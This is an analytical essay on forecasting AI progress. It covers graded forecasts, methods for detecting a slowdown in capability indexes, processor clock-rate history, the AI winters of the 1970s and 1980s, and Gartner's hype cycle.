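Using the line to forecast when programming will be automated also requires knowing what score that would take, which nobody knows. Suppose one person thinks 175 points would be enough and another thinks 200. At 14 points a year from Astra's 167, the first expects automated programming in spring 2027 and the second in early 2029. Their forecasts are almost two years apart even though they agree about the pace of progress.

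### Which forecasts people remember and can grade

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a blog post predicting what AI would look like up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that "he got it all right", but then lists several errors, such as placing AI's success at the board game Diplomacy three years too late. The post was too detailed for luck to be the whole explanation, but luck can produce impressive records, and successful forecasts attract attention after the fact. If 1,000 people each make five independent predictions with a 50% chance of coming true, about 31 of them will get all five right.

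*AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's skill than his first successful forecast, because people were paying attention to it before they knew the outcome. It has been respectably accurate but predicted faster progress than has occurred, as one would expect if his first success was part skill and part luck.

Publishing every result helps with this problem. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Even a complete record is hard to compare with others, because forecasters can raise their hit rate by choosing safer predictions.

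Many predictions are never graded. The survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category, so the question has no answer. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses eight major predictions from a well-known 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as wrong, and the other four as open or too early to judge.

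Most of the questions that forecasters can grade are about benchmarks, because benchmarks produce a number on a known date. We therefore know most about forecasts of well-defined tasks, on which AI has improved quickly, and little about forecasts of messier work. Sarma and colleagues conclude that too few forecasts have resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

Timing also biases the record. Until AGI arrives, only early predictions of its date can be proven wrong. A prediction of 2025 has already failed, while 2050 has not, even if it turns out to be less accurate. The bias is reversed for claims that AI won't be able to do something by a certain year, because a single success refutes such a claim immediately, but nobody can confirm it until the deadline.

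The next prominent forecast to be tested is Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that a chance of about 6%. Redwood Research credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but had to define "powerful AI" more precisely before the prediction could be checked.

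## How to tell a partial slowdown from a general one

Marcus in 2022 and Wiblin in January 2026 each gave a lot of weight to a limit on one source of progress, shortly before AI improved a great deal. The limits may well have been real, but it was harder to tell whether they would slow AI progress as a whole.

A partial slowdown affects one input or one kind of ability while overall capability keeps improving at the same pace. In a general slowdown, overall progress slows too. The two are easy to confuse at first because the first sign of either is usually that something specific has stopped improving.

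### A procedure in seven steps

1. Name the dimension that slowed. Pretraining loss, coding scores, prices and the number of users can each slow down alone. A low score is also different from a slow rise. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a new benchmark, built on a complex board game, which suggests that AI struggles to learn from experience. That is a weakness, but the first results on a new test can't show how fast the ability is improving.

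2. Separate inputs from results. Developers can get better results from the same chips and text, or spend more and gain little. Pretraining loss is an awkward case because it is a result of computation but only an input to the finished model. That is how pretraining could stall from 2023 to 2025 without stopping overall progress.

3. Compare the whole frontier, not one company's releases. Meta's best model scored 129 on the ECI in July 2024, and its successor scored only 133 in April 2025. Over roughly the same period, the record rose from 130 to almost 145. Someone who followed only Meta would have seen a slowdown that was not happening elsewhere.

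4. Discard saturated tests. On a benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI, a gain of 3.5 ECI points raises a score of 50% to about 68%. The same gain raises a score of 98.5% to only 99.3%. Tests that are far too hard are no better, since a weak model and a much weaker one can both score zero.

5. Ask whether another input took over. When one method stops paying off, developers spend their money on others, as they did with reasoning training. The replacement may have a limit of its own, so a forecaster also needs to ask how long it can last.

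6. Test whether the trend changed by more than measurement error. Scores vary even when the underlying pace is steady, and two or three disappointing releases can easily look like a new trend.

7. Check whether the change reaches practical use. Naam's figures suggest that AI's reliability on real research tasks rose much more slowly than its test scores in 2026. People who use AI for such work might therefore hardly notice a slowdown in scores, and steady scores might hide a slowdown that matters to them.

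### Epoch AI's tests for a change of pace

The sixth step is to test for a slowdown with the approach Epoch AI used in an April 2026 report to test whether AI progress had sped up. Epoch AI used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes, one made from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, which requires models to write working code.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, $y = a + bt$. Another was a line that could break once:

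$$y = a + bt + c \cdot \max(0,\ t - t_0)$$

Here $t_0$ is the date of the break and $c$ is the change in slope, so a positive $c$ means progress sped up. Epoch AI kept the break only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. A third option used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which could differ in height as well as slope. The other five curves bent upwards smoothly, some gently and some sharply. A test for a slowdown would also need curves that flatten, such as an S-curve.

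Epoch AI judged each curve by its predictions, not by its fit to past data. For the ECI, it fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured each curve's error in predicting later models. Then it added the next model and repeated the process. The main score was a curve's typical error over the following six months.

The evidence for faster progress was strong on three of the four measures. The two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level than the others and improved about two to three times as fast. For METR's horizon, this means a shorter doubling time.

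The finding is fairly robust to the choice of models. Epoch AI got similar results when it used only record-setting models and when it used all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also tried filling in the days between records with a straight line, because more frequent releases can make progress look faster even if the pace is the same.

The shape of the growth is less certain. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two-line model, and they lead to very different forecasts. The two-line model also benefits from hindsight. Nobody fitting curves in June 2024 would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI had not released any yet.

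WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line predicted progress on it best, with no sign of acceleration. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused reinforcement learning on these conditions, so progress there may really have kept its old pace. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so the analysis could also have missed an acceleration.

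The three measures that sped up are mostly about programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Its study shows a general acceleration only in the kinds of work that benchmarks cover well.

### The 90% speed-up of April 2024

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, compared only two descriptions of the ECI record, a straight line and a line with one break. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration. The analysis also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

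The broken line fits better, as a line with more parameters almost always does, so Epoch AI used two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Lower is better on both. The straight line got 48.8 and 50.4, and the broken line got 43.6 and 47.0. The first pair of scores gives odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the break:

$$e^{(48.8 - 43.6)/2} \approx 13.5$$

The second pair gives odds of about 6 to 1. Epoch AI also randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, and the broken line did better about 90% of the time on the first score and 80% on the second. This is good evidence for a change of pace, but not overwhelming, because it rests on only 17 record-setting models.

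The size and date of the change are much less certain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Scores for models from before 2023 are particularly uncertain, which makes the earlier rate harder to estimate.

The date is a little odd if reasoning models caused the acceleration, because even the end of the interval is before the release of o1-preview in September 2024. This may be partly because Epoch AI's broken line can't jump, so if reasoning models brought a sudden gain, the line has to steepen earlier to reach the new level. The two separate lines in the April 2026 report avoid this problem.

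Reasoning training can't explain all of the acceleration in any case, because about half of the index's gain in 2024 came without it.

Ho and colleagues had found almost the same break with the early version of the index, a 1.95-fold acceleration, also in April 2024. This is only weak confirmation, since the two analyses use much of the same data. Ho and colleagues' rule for detecting an acceleration required at least a doubling, so an acceleration that most people would now consider important fell just short of the threshold.

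### How long a slowdown could go unseen

Suppose that in June 2026, when the ECI record was about 162, its growth had halved from 14 points a year to 7. The table shows how slowly the difference would have appeared.

| Months after the change | Record at 14 points a year | Record at 7 points a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 165.5 | 163.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 169 | 165.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 172.5 | 167.3 | 5.3 |
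| 12 | 176 | 169 | 7 |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which set the record that month, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. That margin of error for one model, about three points either way, is nearly as large as the gap after six months.

Comparing two models is harder still, because both scores are uncertain. If each is off by up to three points and the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is

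$$\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$$

At the old pace, the record should rise seven points in six months. With this margin, the measured gain could be from about 3 to 11 points, so a gain of 3.5 would not be especially surprising. The models take many of the same tests, so their errors are partly shared and the true margin is probably somewhat smaller.

Epoch AI's prediction interval for future record-setting models leads to a similar conclusion. If growth had halved on 9 June 2026, a model exactly on the slower path would not have fallen below the 90% interval until mid-December. That model alone would still be weak evidence of a slowdown, since about one in 20 models should fall below the interval even if growth has not slowed. The slowdown in this example is hypothetical, as GPT-6 Astra was slightly above the old trend in September.

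Fitting a line through several models reduces the error, but new records come about every eight weeks, so six months add only about three. Anyone who announces a slowdown after three months is mostly guessing. After a year, the gap should be easy to see.

A slowdown also takes longer to detect than an acceleration by the same factor. If growth doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the gap would reach 3.5 points in three months, compared with six months if growth halved. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it usually detected a doubling within two to three months when noise was moderate. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

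Quick detection also brought many false alarms. When the simulated data contained no acceleration at all, the method reported one 38% of the time on average. Suppose that a real acceleration begins in one period out of ten, and that the method always catches it. The chance that an alarm is real is then only

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.38} \approx 23\%$$

Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof. The first five steps of the procedure are a sensible way to investigate. For example, if scores flatten and developers have also run short of chips with no obvious replacement, a real slowdown is much more likely than the scores alone suggest.

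### Why processor clock speeds stopped rising

Computer processors offer a case with a much longer record. A processor's clock rate is the number of steps it performs per second. Buyers who judged computers by clock rate would have concluded that progress ended in the early 2000s. Hennessy and Patterson's *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026) gives the yearly growth of both clock rates and performance, measured as speed on a standard set of programs.

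| Period | Clock rate | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | under 15% | 22–25% |
| 1986–2003 | almost 40% | 52% |
| 2003–2011 | nearly flat | 23% |
| 2011–2015 | nearly flat | under 12% |
| Since 2015 | nearly flat | 9% |

The fastest processors of 2003 and 2022 both ran at 3.2 GHz, although the newer one could reach 5.1 GHz in short bursts. If clock rates had kept growing by 40% a year, they would have reached about 1,900 GHz by 2022.

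The reason was heat. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is its electrical load (capacitance), $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock rate. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard observed that smaller transistors could run faster without a chip using more power for its area. This is called Dennard scaling, and it worked because the voltage could fall as the transistors shrank.

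The next table shows idealised figures for a chip generation whose transistors are 1.4 times smaller in each direction, so twice as many fit in the same area. All values are relative to the previous generation.

| | Voltage falls, faster clock | Same voltage, faster clock | Same voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock rate | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
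| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Transistors in the same area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power for the same area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

As long as voltages kept falling, each generation of chips got a faster clock and twice the transistors for the same power. Voltages fell from 5 volts to just under 1 volt in 20 years, which cut the energy of each switch by a factor of about 25, not counting the further savings from lower capacitance. Voltages stopped falling around 2004 because chips would not have worked dependably at lower ones, and from then on a faster clock made a chip hotter. Transistors also leak current when they are off, and the leakage gets worse as they shrink.

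Early microprocessors used less than a watt, while a recent server chip uses 270 watts, close to the limit of air cooling. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also gives power as the main reason for the stall and says further increases had become economically questionable. Liquid cooling now allows chips of nearly 1,000 watts, so the limit was partly economic.

In 2004 Intel cancelled its fastest single-processor designs and turned to chips with several processors, or cores. The power formula shows why. Lowering both the voltage and the clock rate of a core by 15% cuts its power to $0.85^3 \approx 61\%$ of the original. Two such cores use about 1.2 times the power of the original core but can do up to 1.7 times as much work, if the work can be divided between them.

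### What continued and what was lost

Clock rate is an input, but users want finished work. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, lists how much each input contributed to a roughly million-fold increase in total processor throughput over 40 years. Clock rates rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz, or about ten doublings. Wider data paths added two doublings, executing more instructions per step added three or four, and going from one core to 32 added five. The clock provided about half of the doublings, so it was always going to be difficult to replace.

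Transistor counts kept rising too, but more slowly than Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have predicted. Hennessy and Patterson compare a 1.17-billion-transistor chip from their 2010 edition with a 2022 chip that had 20 billion, only about a fifth of the predicted number.

More cores help only with the parts of a program that can run side by side. If a share $s$ of the work has to run in sequence, the gain from $n$ cores is limited by Amdahl's law:

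$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1 - s)/n}$$

With $s = 10\%$, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast and 32 cores make it 7.8 times as fast, but no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. If half the work has to run in sequence, the limit is twice as fast.

Hennessy and Patterson's comparison of Intel chips from 2010 and 2021 shows this loss. The maximum number of instructions per second rose by almost 80%, but the delay for one simple operation also rose, from four nanoseconds to five. The performance figures in the first table may understate the loss, because since 2007 the fastest results have used software that automatically spreads a program over several cores.

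Most of the procedure gives a clear answer for processors. The textbook tracks the fastest processors from all makers, not just Intel's. The standard programs went through six versions, and the textbook links them using computers that ran two versions, much as the ECI links benchmarks using models tested on both. Clock rates stayed flat for two decades, far too long for measurement error to explain. The other two answers, whether another input took over and whether users noticed, depend on what the computers were used for.

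For an ordinary program, other inputs made up for only part of the loss. A processor becomes about 66 times as fast in a decade if its speed grows 52% a year, but only 2.4 times as fast if it grows 9%. The stall in clock rates had become a general slowdown for this kind of computing.

AI training consists largely of calculations that can run side by side, which suits graphics chips with many small cores. The rapid growth in training computation that O'Neill and colleagues report began in 2010, after clock rates had levelled off. Much of that growth came from buying more chips, so individual chips didn't necessarily improve as fast. But someone who used clock rates to forecast the computing power available for AI would have greatly underestimated it.

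### Is there always another dimension that is still rising?

A critic could object that this procedure makes it too easy to deny a slowdown, because anyone who tracks enough dimensions will always find one that is rising. After 2004, an enthusiast could point to transistor counts, then to cores, then to graphics chips, while someone whose program could not be split across cores saw little improvement.

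The objection is right about searching for good news after the fact. Suppose that progress has stopped on all of ten independent measures, and noise gives each a 10% chance of appearing to rise. The chance that at least one appears to rise is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

A sceptic looking for a plateau can make the same mistake in reverse, for example by choosing WeirdML V2, which showed no change of pace during the acceleration that began in 2024.

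The best protection against confusing the two is to choose the result that matters before looking at the data. A rising input then counts as progress only if it improves that result. Someone who cared about the speed of a program that can't be split across cores should have called the end of Dennard scaling a slowdown, however many cores Intel added, but someone who cared about training AI had no reason to. They could disagree about whether progress slowed and both be right.

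For AI, an overall index such as the ECI prevents much of the cherry-picking. But it could keep rising even if AI stopped improving at work that is hard to check. A forecaster who cares mainly about such work needs a different measure, even if it is less precise.

A forecaster can also state in advance what would count as a slowdown. If the ECI record rises 14 points a year from GPT-6 Astra's 167, it would reach 181 by September 2027. At half that pace, it would reach 174. A fair rule would be to count any record below the midpoint, 177.5, as a slowdown on this index, regardless of what happens to prices, chips or pretraining loss. Even after a full year, the midpoint is only 3.5 points from either projection, roughly the margin of error on a single model.

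## The AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s

AI progress can also slow because people stop paying for it. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it collapse. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates two major ones, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. Garvy writes in *Broken Promises* (2018) that AI booms "have always been followed by busts". Three things contributed to both winters: researchers promised far more than they could deliver, they then ran into a technical limit, and the few funders they depended on changed their minds. The chance of another winter depends partly on how much each cause mattered.

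### Promises from 1958 to 1972

The perceptron was an early neural network that learned from examples. According to The Conversation's *We've been here before*, the US Navy, which funded the work, said in 1958 that the perceptron would lead to machines that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce and be aware of their own existence.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made predictions with dates. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes two from 1960 in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM). In the 1973 *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill describes similar claims in letters that "able and respected scientists" had sent him a year earlier.

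| Made in | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Machines will match the brain's problem-solving | about 1970 |
| 1960 | Machines will be able to do any human job in an organisation | well before 1985 |
| 1972 | An all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person is possible | 1980s |
| 1972 | Machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence | 2000 |

None of these predictions came true on time. But exaggeration was normal in computing, so hype alone doesn't explain why AI lost its funding. Haigh points out that results in graphics and databases eventually surpassed equally optimistic predictions.

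### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation lost its funding first. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated selected Russian sentences into readable English, such as "TNT is produced from coal." US agencies wanted to read Soviet science, so they paid for more research. The National Science Foundation's grants to MIT for this work grew from $18,700 in 1954 to $225,000 in 1962.

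In 1964 the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and the CIA funded the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that nobody had produced useful machine translations of general scientific text without human help, and that none were "in immediate prospect". The committee printed recent output from four systems. One of them, essentially Georgetown's, translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets". The committee found the recent output less readable than the sentences from the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration, which it called "deceptively encouraging".

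The main technical obstacle was that translation programs could not reliably tell what a text meant. The Russian word *mir* can mean "world" or "peace", and some programs printed "world/peace" and left the choice to the reader. Victor Yngve of MIT told the committee's chairman that researchers lacked the basic knowledge for fully automatic translation, and he had written elsewhere that a machine would have to "understand" the text.

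Machine translation was also poor value. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing narrowed the gap but used up the savings. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while contract translators charged $33. There was no shortage of translators either. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

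ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and related work at about $20 million over ten years. It recommended less money for practical translation projects, but its chairman asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for basic research on language and computers. That would have been more than the annual average for the previous decade.

Funders mostly followed the first half of this advice. Haigh writes that American funding for machine translation dried up. According to Hutchins (1996), most funded research on language processing at the time aimed at full-scale translation, so the cuts affected a much wider field. The translation company Pangeanic says the report's impact has been somewhat exaggerated, since a few projects continued, notably at Wayne State University.

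Nine years later, Locke (1975) wrote that computers still could not predict meaning. This suggests that the technical limit was real, although by then few people had the money to work on it. Yngve had been rightly convinced that automatic translation would one day be possible and that faster computers would make it affordable, and he was also right that nobody could predict when.

### The Lighthill report and the cuts of the 1970s

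Britain's Science Research Council commissioned James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to review AI research. He had no background in the field and spent two months on the review. According to an archive's introduction to his report, the council wanted an unbiased view, but Haigh says it wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, complained that Lighthill listed many researchers but cited none of their papers.

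Lighthill approved of computer models of the brain and of automation for specific jobs. He saw little value in general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect the two. His main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has $b$ choices at each of $d$ steps, the number of possible sequences is

$$N = b^d$$

Ten choices at each of ten steps give ten billion possible sequences. A computer 1,000 times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time, so even steady gains would require computing power to grow exponentially. The programs that worked avoided most of this search by using human knowledge. Lighthill gave the example of DENDRAL, which used a great deal of detailed chemistry to work out the structure of compounds.

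He was right about search but too pessimistic about learning from examples. He thought such learning was feasible only for tiny vocabularies, and he called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach". Computers now read handwriting and translate between languages using methods that learn from examples.

British universities and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. In the United States, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research without a direct military purpose. According to Haigh, worries about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War led to the law. The law would probably have hurt AI laboratories even if their results had been better.

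Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an AI winter. The main American association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, and the term "artificial intelligence" became more common in books. These figures don't show that funding held up, but they suggest that the cuts mainly hurt a few famous laboratories, whose researchers later wrote much of the field's history.

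### Expert systems and the boom of the 1980s

Lighthill had noticed that programs did best when they contained specialist knowledge, and in the 1980s companies built an industry on that idea. An expert system applies rules taken from a human expert. A "knowledge engineer" interviews the expert, writes down candidate rules and runs them on test cases. When the system makes a mistake, the engineer traces the chain of rules behind it and asks the expert what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who led the approach, claimed that a system with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's judgement.

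The most famous example was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into plans for building the machines. The first version had 480 rules. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh reports that DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system. *A History of AI* gives a lower figure, $25 million, for XCON.

Governments followed with funding, largely out of fear of Japan. Japan's Fifth Generation project included work on computers that people could operate using ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the US government invested massively in expert systems. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case. Britain and the European Community started their own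 programmes.

An American industrial consortium formed to counter Japan also backed Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge as rules. Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. Haigh writes that the consortium gave Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million, a total so large that it may include other projects. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but Lenat's vision did not come true.

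The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned in 1984 that expectations were too high. His worst case for the next five years was that DARPA's vehicles would fail, Japan's project would go nowhere, every startup would collapse and researchers would rename their projects to get funding. He said some people called this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought this scenario was unlikely, but much of it happened.

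### Why the expert-systems market collapsed

Experts found it hard to put what they knew into words, and the expert systems built from their knowledge often failed outside a narrow subject. Adding rules also made a system harder to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems.

Those employees were probably still worth their salaries. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, well below the savings DEC reported. But DEC's success, the best known, was a poor guide to what most customers could expect, because a company that stood to save only $2 million would have spent all of it on 20 such specialists.

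Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which companies such as Oracle were selling at about the same time. Relational databases had also begun as a bold academic idea that many people doubted, but customers could use them without a permanent team of rare specialists, and they became standard in business.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed for a different reason. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) covers the business histories of firms such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Sun then undercut these firms with cheaper, ordinary workstations. General-purpose processors were improving by 52% a year, so a Lisp machine that started out five times as fast as an ordinary workstation would have lost its lead in less than four years unless its maker improved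 it too.

Wikipedia dates the collapse to 1987. It was a disaster for the industry, but fast progress in computing caused it, so it is poor evidence that the technology had reached a limit.

DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of the same year. Reagan-era budget cuts and disappointing results both contributed to the agency's retreat. Its leaders then moved the money to high-performance computing for numerical work. In Japan, the Fifth Generation project ended in the 1990s without reaching its original goals.

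### What continued and what later succeeded

The second winter lasted a long time. Haigh reports in another Communications of the ACM article that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Research grants became harder to get, though he found no sign that universities stopped teaching AI. In South Korea, funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the slump wasn't worldwide.

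Some of the surviving work continued under other names. Companies used rule-based programs as "business logic" and in network security. DARPA's work on speech recognition had progressed well, and vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University became a basis for later self-driving cars. Researchers kept developing neural networks under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", although a leading 1983 AI textbook had dismissed the approach in two sentences.

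Meanwhile, at the growth rates in Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, processors became more than 6,000 times as fast between 1986 and 2011. Neural networks could make good use of the extra speed and the larger datasets that came with it, and they dominated AI within a few years. This fits Leicht's argument that computing power accumulates during a plateau and makes the next advance faster.

DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. This was wrong for expert systems, because faster computers don't help people write or maintain rules. A forecaster who expects more computing power to end a plateau also needs a reason to expect a method that can use it.

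### Funding conditions then and now

The next table compares the expert-systems boom with the present one, using figures from earlier sections for the present.

| | 1980s | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | DEC reported savings of over $40 million a year | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined revenue of $30.4 billion a year at the end of 2025 |
| Users | Mostly companies that could hire specialists | 51% of American adults had used AI to research topics by March 2026 |
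| Funders | Governments, large companies and startup investors | Paying customers, private investors and large technology companies |
| Measured progress | No common index of capability | The ECI record has risen 14 points a year since September 2024 |

The first row is only a rough comparison because it sets savings against revenue, but the revenue is 760 times DEC's savings, or about 250 times after allowing for inflation. The difference in users may matter more. When a few agencies paid for most of the research, one report or law could remove much of the field's income. Hundreds of millions of people now each decide whether to use a chatbot, and they are unlikely to all stop at once.

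Having more funders protects AI from another winter less than it seems to. Several governments, large corporations and private investors funded the boom of the 1980s, and it ended anyway because they all depended on the same expectation about expert systems. Today's investors also share an expectation, which is that AI will soon be worth far more than it earns now.

### Could there be another winter?

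Historians have good reasons to be wary of assuming steady progress. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes disappointment as the main theme of AI's history, because techniques that impressed people on toy problems failed in practical use. The gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's records of real research tasks is a milder version of the same problem. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares the expert-systems boom with the current one and warns that a commercial bust also affects research funding.

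In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about AI's future are largely disagreements about how technology develops over the long term. They place a heavy burden of proof on people who consider a transformation certain. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

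Leicht argued that high spending is a further reason for concern because revenue isn't profit. A company can have millions of satisfied customers and still be unable to pay for a training run ten times as expensive as the last. Investors could cut back if revenue merely grew more slowly than they had assumed.

The historical record doesn't strongly support the claim that AI booms always end in busts. Garvy's essay covers just two booms, and Haigh disputes that the first ended in a general bust. The technology also works much better now. In 1964, machine translations of scientific articles were harder to read than those in a demonstration ten years earlier, and most buyers of expert systems struggled to use them. Today's models keep improving on tests that they failed a year earlier, and customers keep paying for them. A return to the scarce funding and few users of 1974 or 1990 therefore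 seems unlikely, but a sharp fall in investment is quite possible.

### A funding slump without a plateau, and the reverse

Funding and technical progress don't always fall together. In machine translation, progress stalled before funding fell. Grants to MIT grew twelvefold in eight years while programs still could not deal with meaning. Pretraining similarly stalled from 2023 to 2025 while investment kept growing. By contrast, speech recognition was improving in the late 1980s when DARPA lost interest in the wider programme.

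A funding slump might slow AI sooner today than it did then, because progress now depends on ever larger amounts of computation. Suppose, as in Cotra's calculation, that growth in training computation causes half of the 14 points that the ECI record gains each year. If companies stopped increasing computation, the pace would fall to about seven points a year, and perhaps lower as researchers ran short of chips for experiments. Cheaper chips would offset some of the loss, since the same budget would buy more computation each year. The record would therefore keep rising during a slump that investors might already call a winter.

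## Driverless cars, solar power and the hype cycle

Many people in the technology industry would not be very worried by such a slump, because they think new technologies normally go through one and recover. The idea comes from the hype cycle, a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced in 1995. Driverless cars seem to have followed it fairly well and solar power hardly at all. Forecasters also expected driverless cars far too soon and greatly underestimated how much solar power there would be.

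### The five phases of the hype cycle

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe the phases in detail:

| Phase | Expectations | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity | Laboratory prototypes, usually nothing to buy |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Press coverage grows and startups multiply | Expensive first products that need a lot of customising |
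| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail in public and the press loses interest | Suppliers merge or close, and the others improve their products; under 5% of potential users have adopted it |
| Slope of enlightenment | Users learn where the technology helps | Second and third generations of products |
| Plateau of productivity | Most people accept that it is useful | About 30% of the intended users have adopted it, and use grows quickly |

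Linden and Fenn argue that most technologies follow this path because people react to new things in much the same way. They advise companies against buying a technology just because it is fashionable or ignoring one just because it has disappointed people. This advice is sensible whether or not the curve is right.

Gartner labelled the vertical axis "visibility" in 2003, and its *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) describes it as expectations. Neither is a measure of capability, and neither has a unit. The horizontal axis has no dates, and Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus. According to Linden and Fenn, the analysts go mainly by the amount of hype at first and give more weight to performance and adoption later, so the meaning of a position changes along the curve.

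Gartner does give rough durations separately. In 2003 it expected a normal technology to take five to eight years, a fast one to take two to four, and a slow one to take up to 20. It now says three to five years is common and some technologies drop out along the way. A forecaster who knows only that a technology is in the trough therefore can't tell whether it will recover soon, in 15 years or never.

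In August 2024 Gartner announced that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) was past the peak of inflated expectations, according to DEVOPSdigest's *Gartner 2024 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies Highlights Developer Productivity, Total Experience* (2024). The record on the ECI rose from 130 at that time to 167 two years later, an increase one and a half times as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Gartner may have been right about businesses' expectations, but anyone who took its announcement as a forecast of capability would have been badly wrong.

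### Do real technologies follow the curve?

Researchers were slow to test the hype cycle. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) observed that the model's popularity seemed to justify it, although there was little experimental confirmation. The paper found a hype-like pattern in publications about organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in screens, but one technology can't show whether that pattern is typical.

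Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's charts for the energy industry from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and coal plants that turn coal into gas first), they compared where Gartner placed them with the number of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and recommended a mathematical model, so that analysts could calculate a position instead of agreeing on one. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's databases and found results that did not fit its reports. They suggested that researchers look for a peak, a disappointment and a recovery within existing models of how technologies develop, without assuming that every technology has all three.

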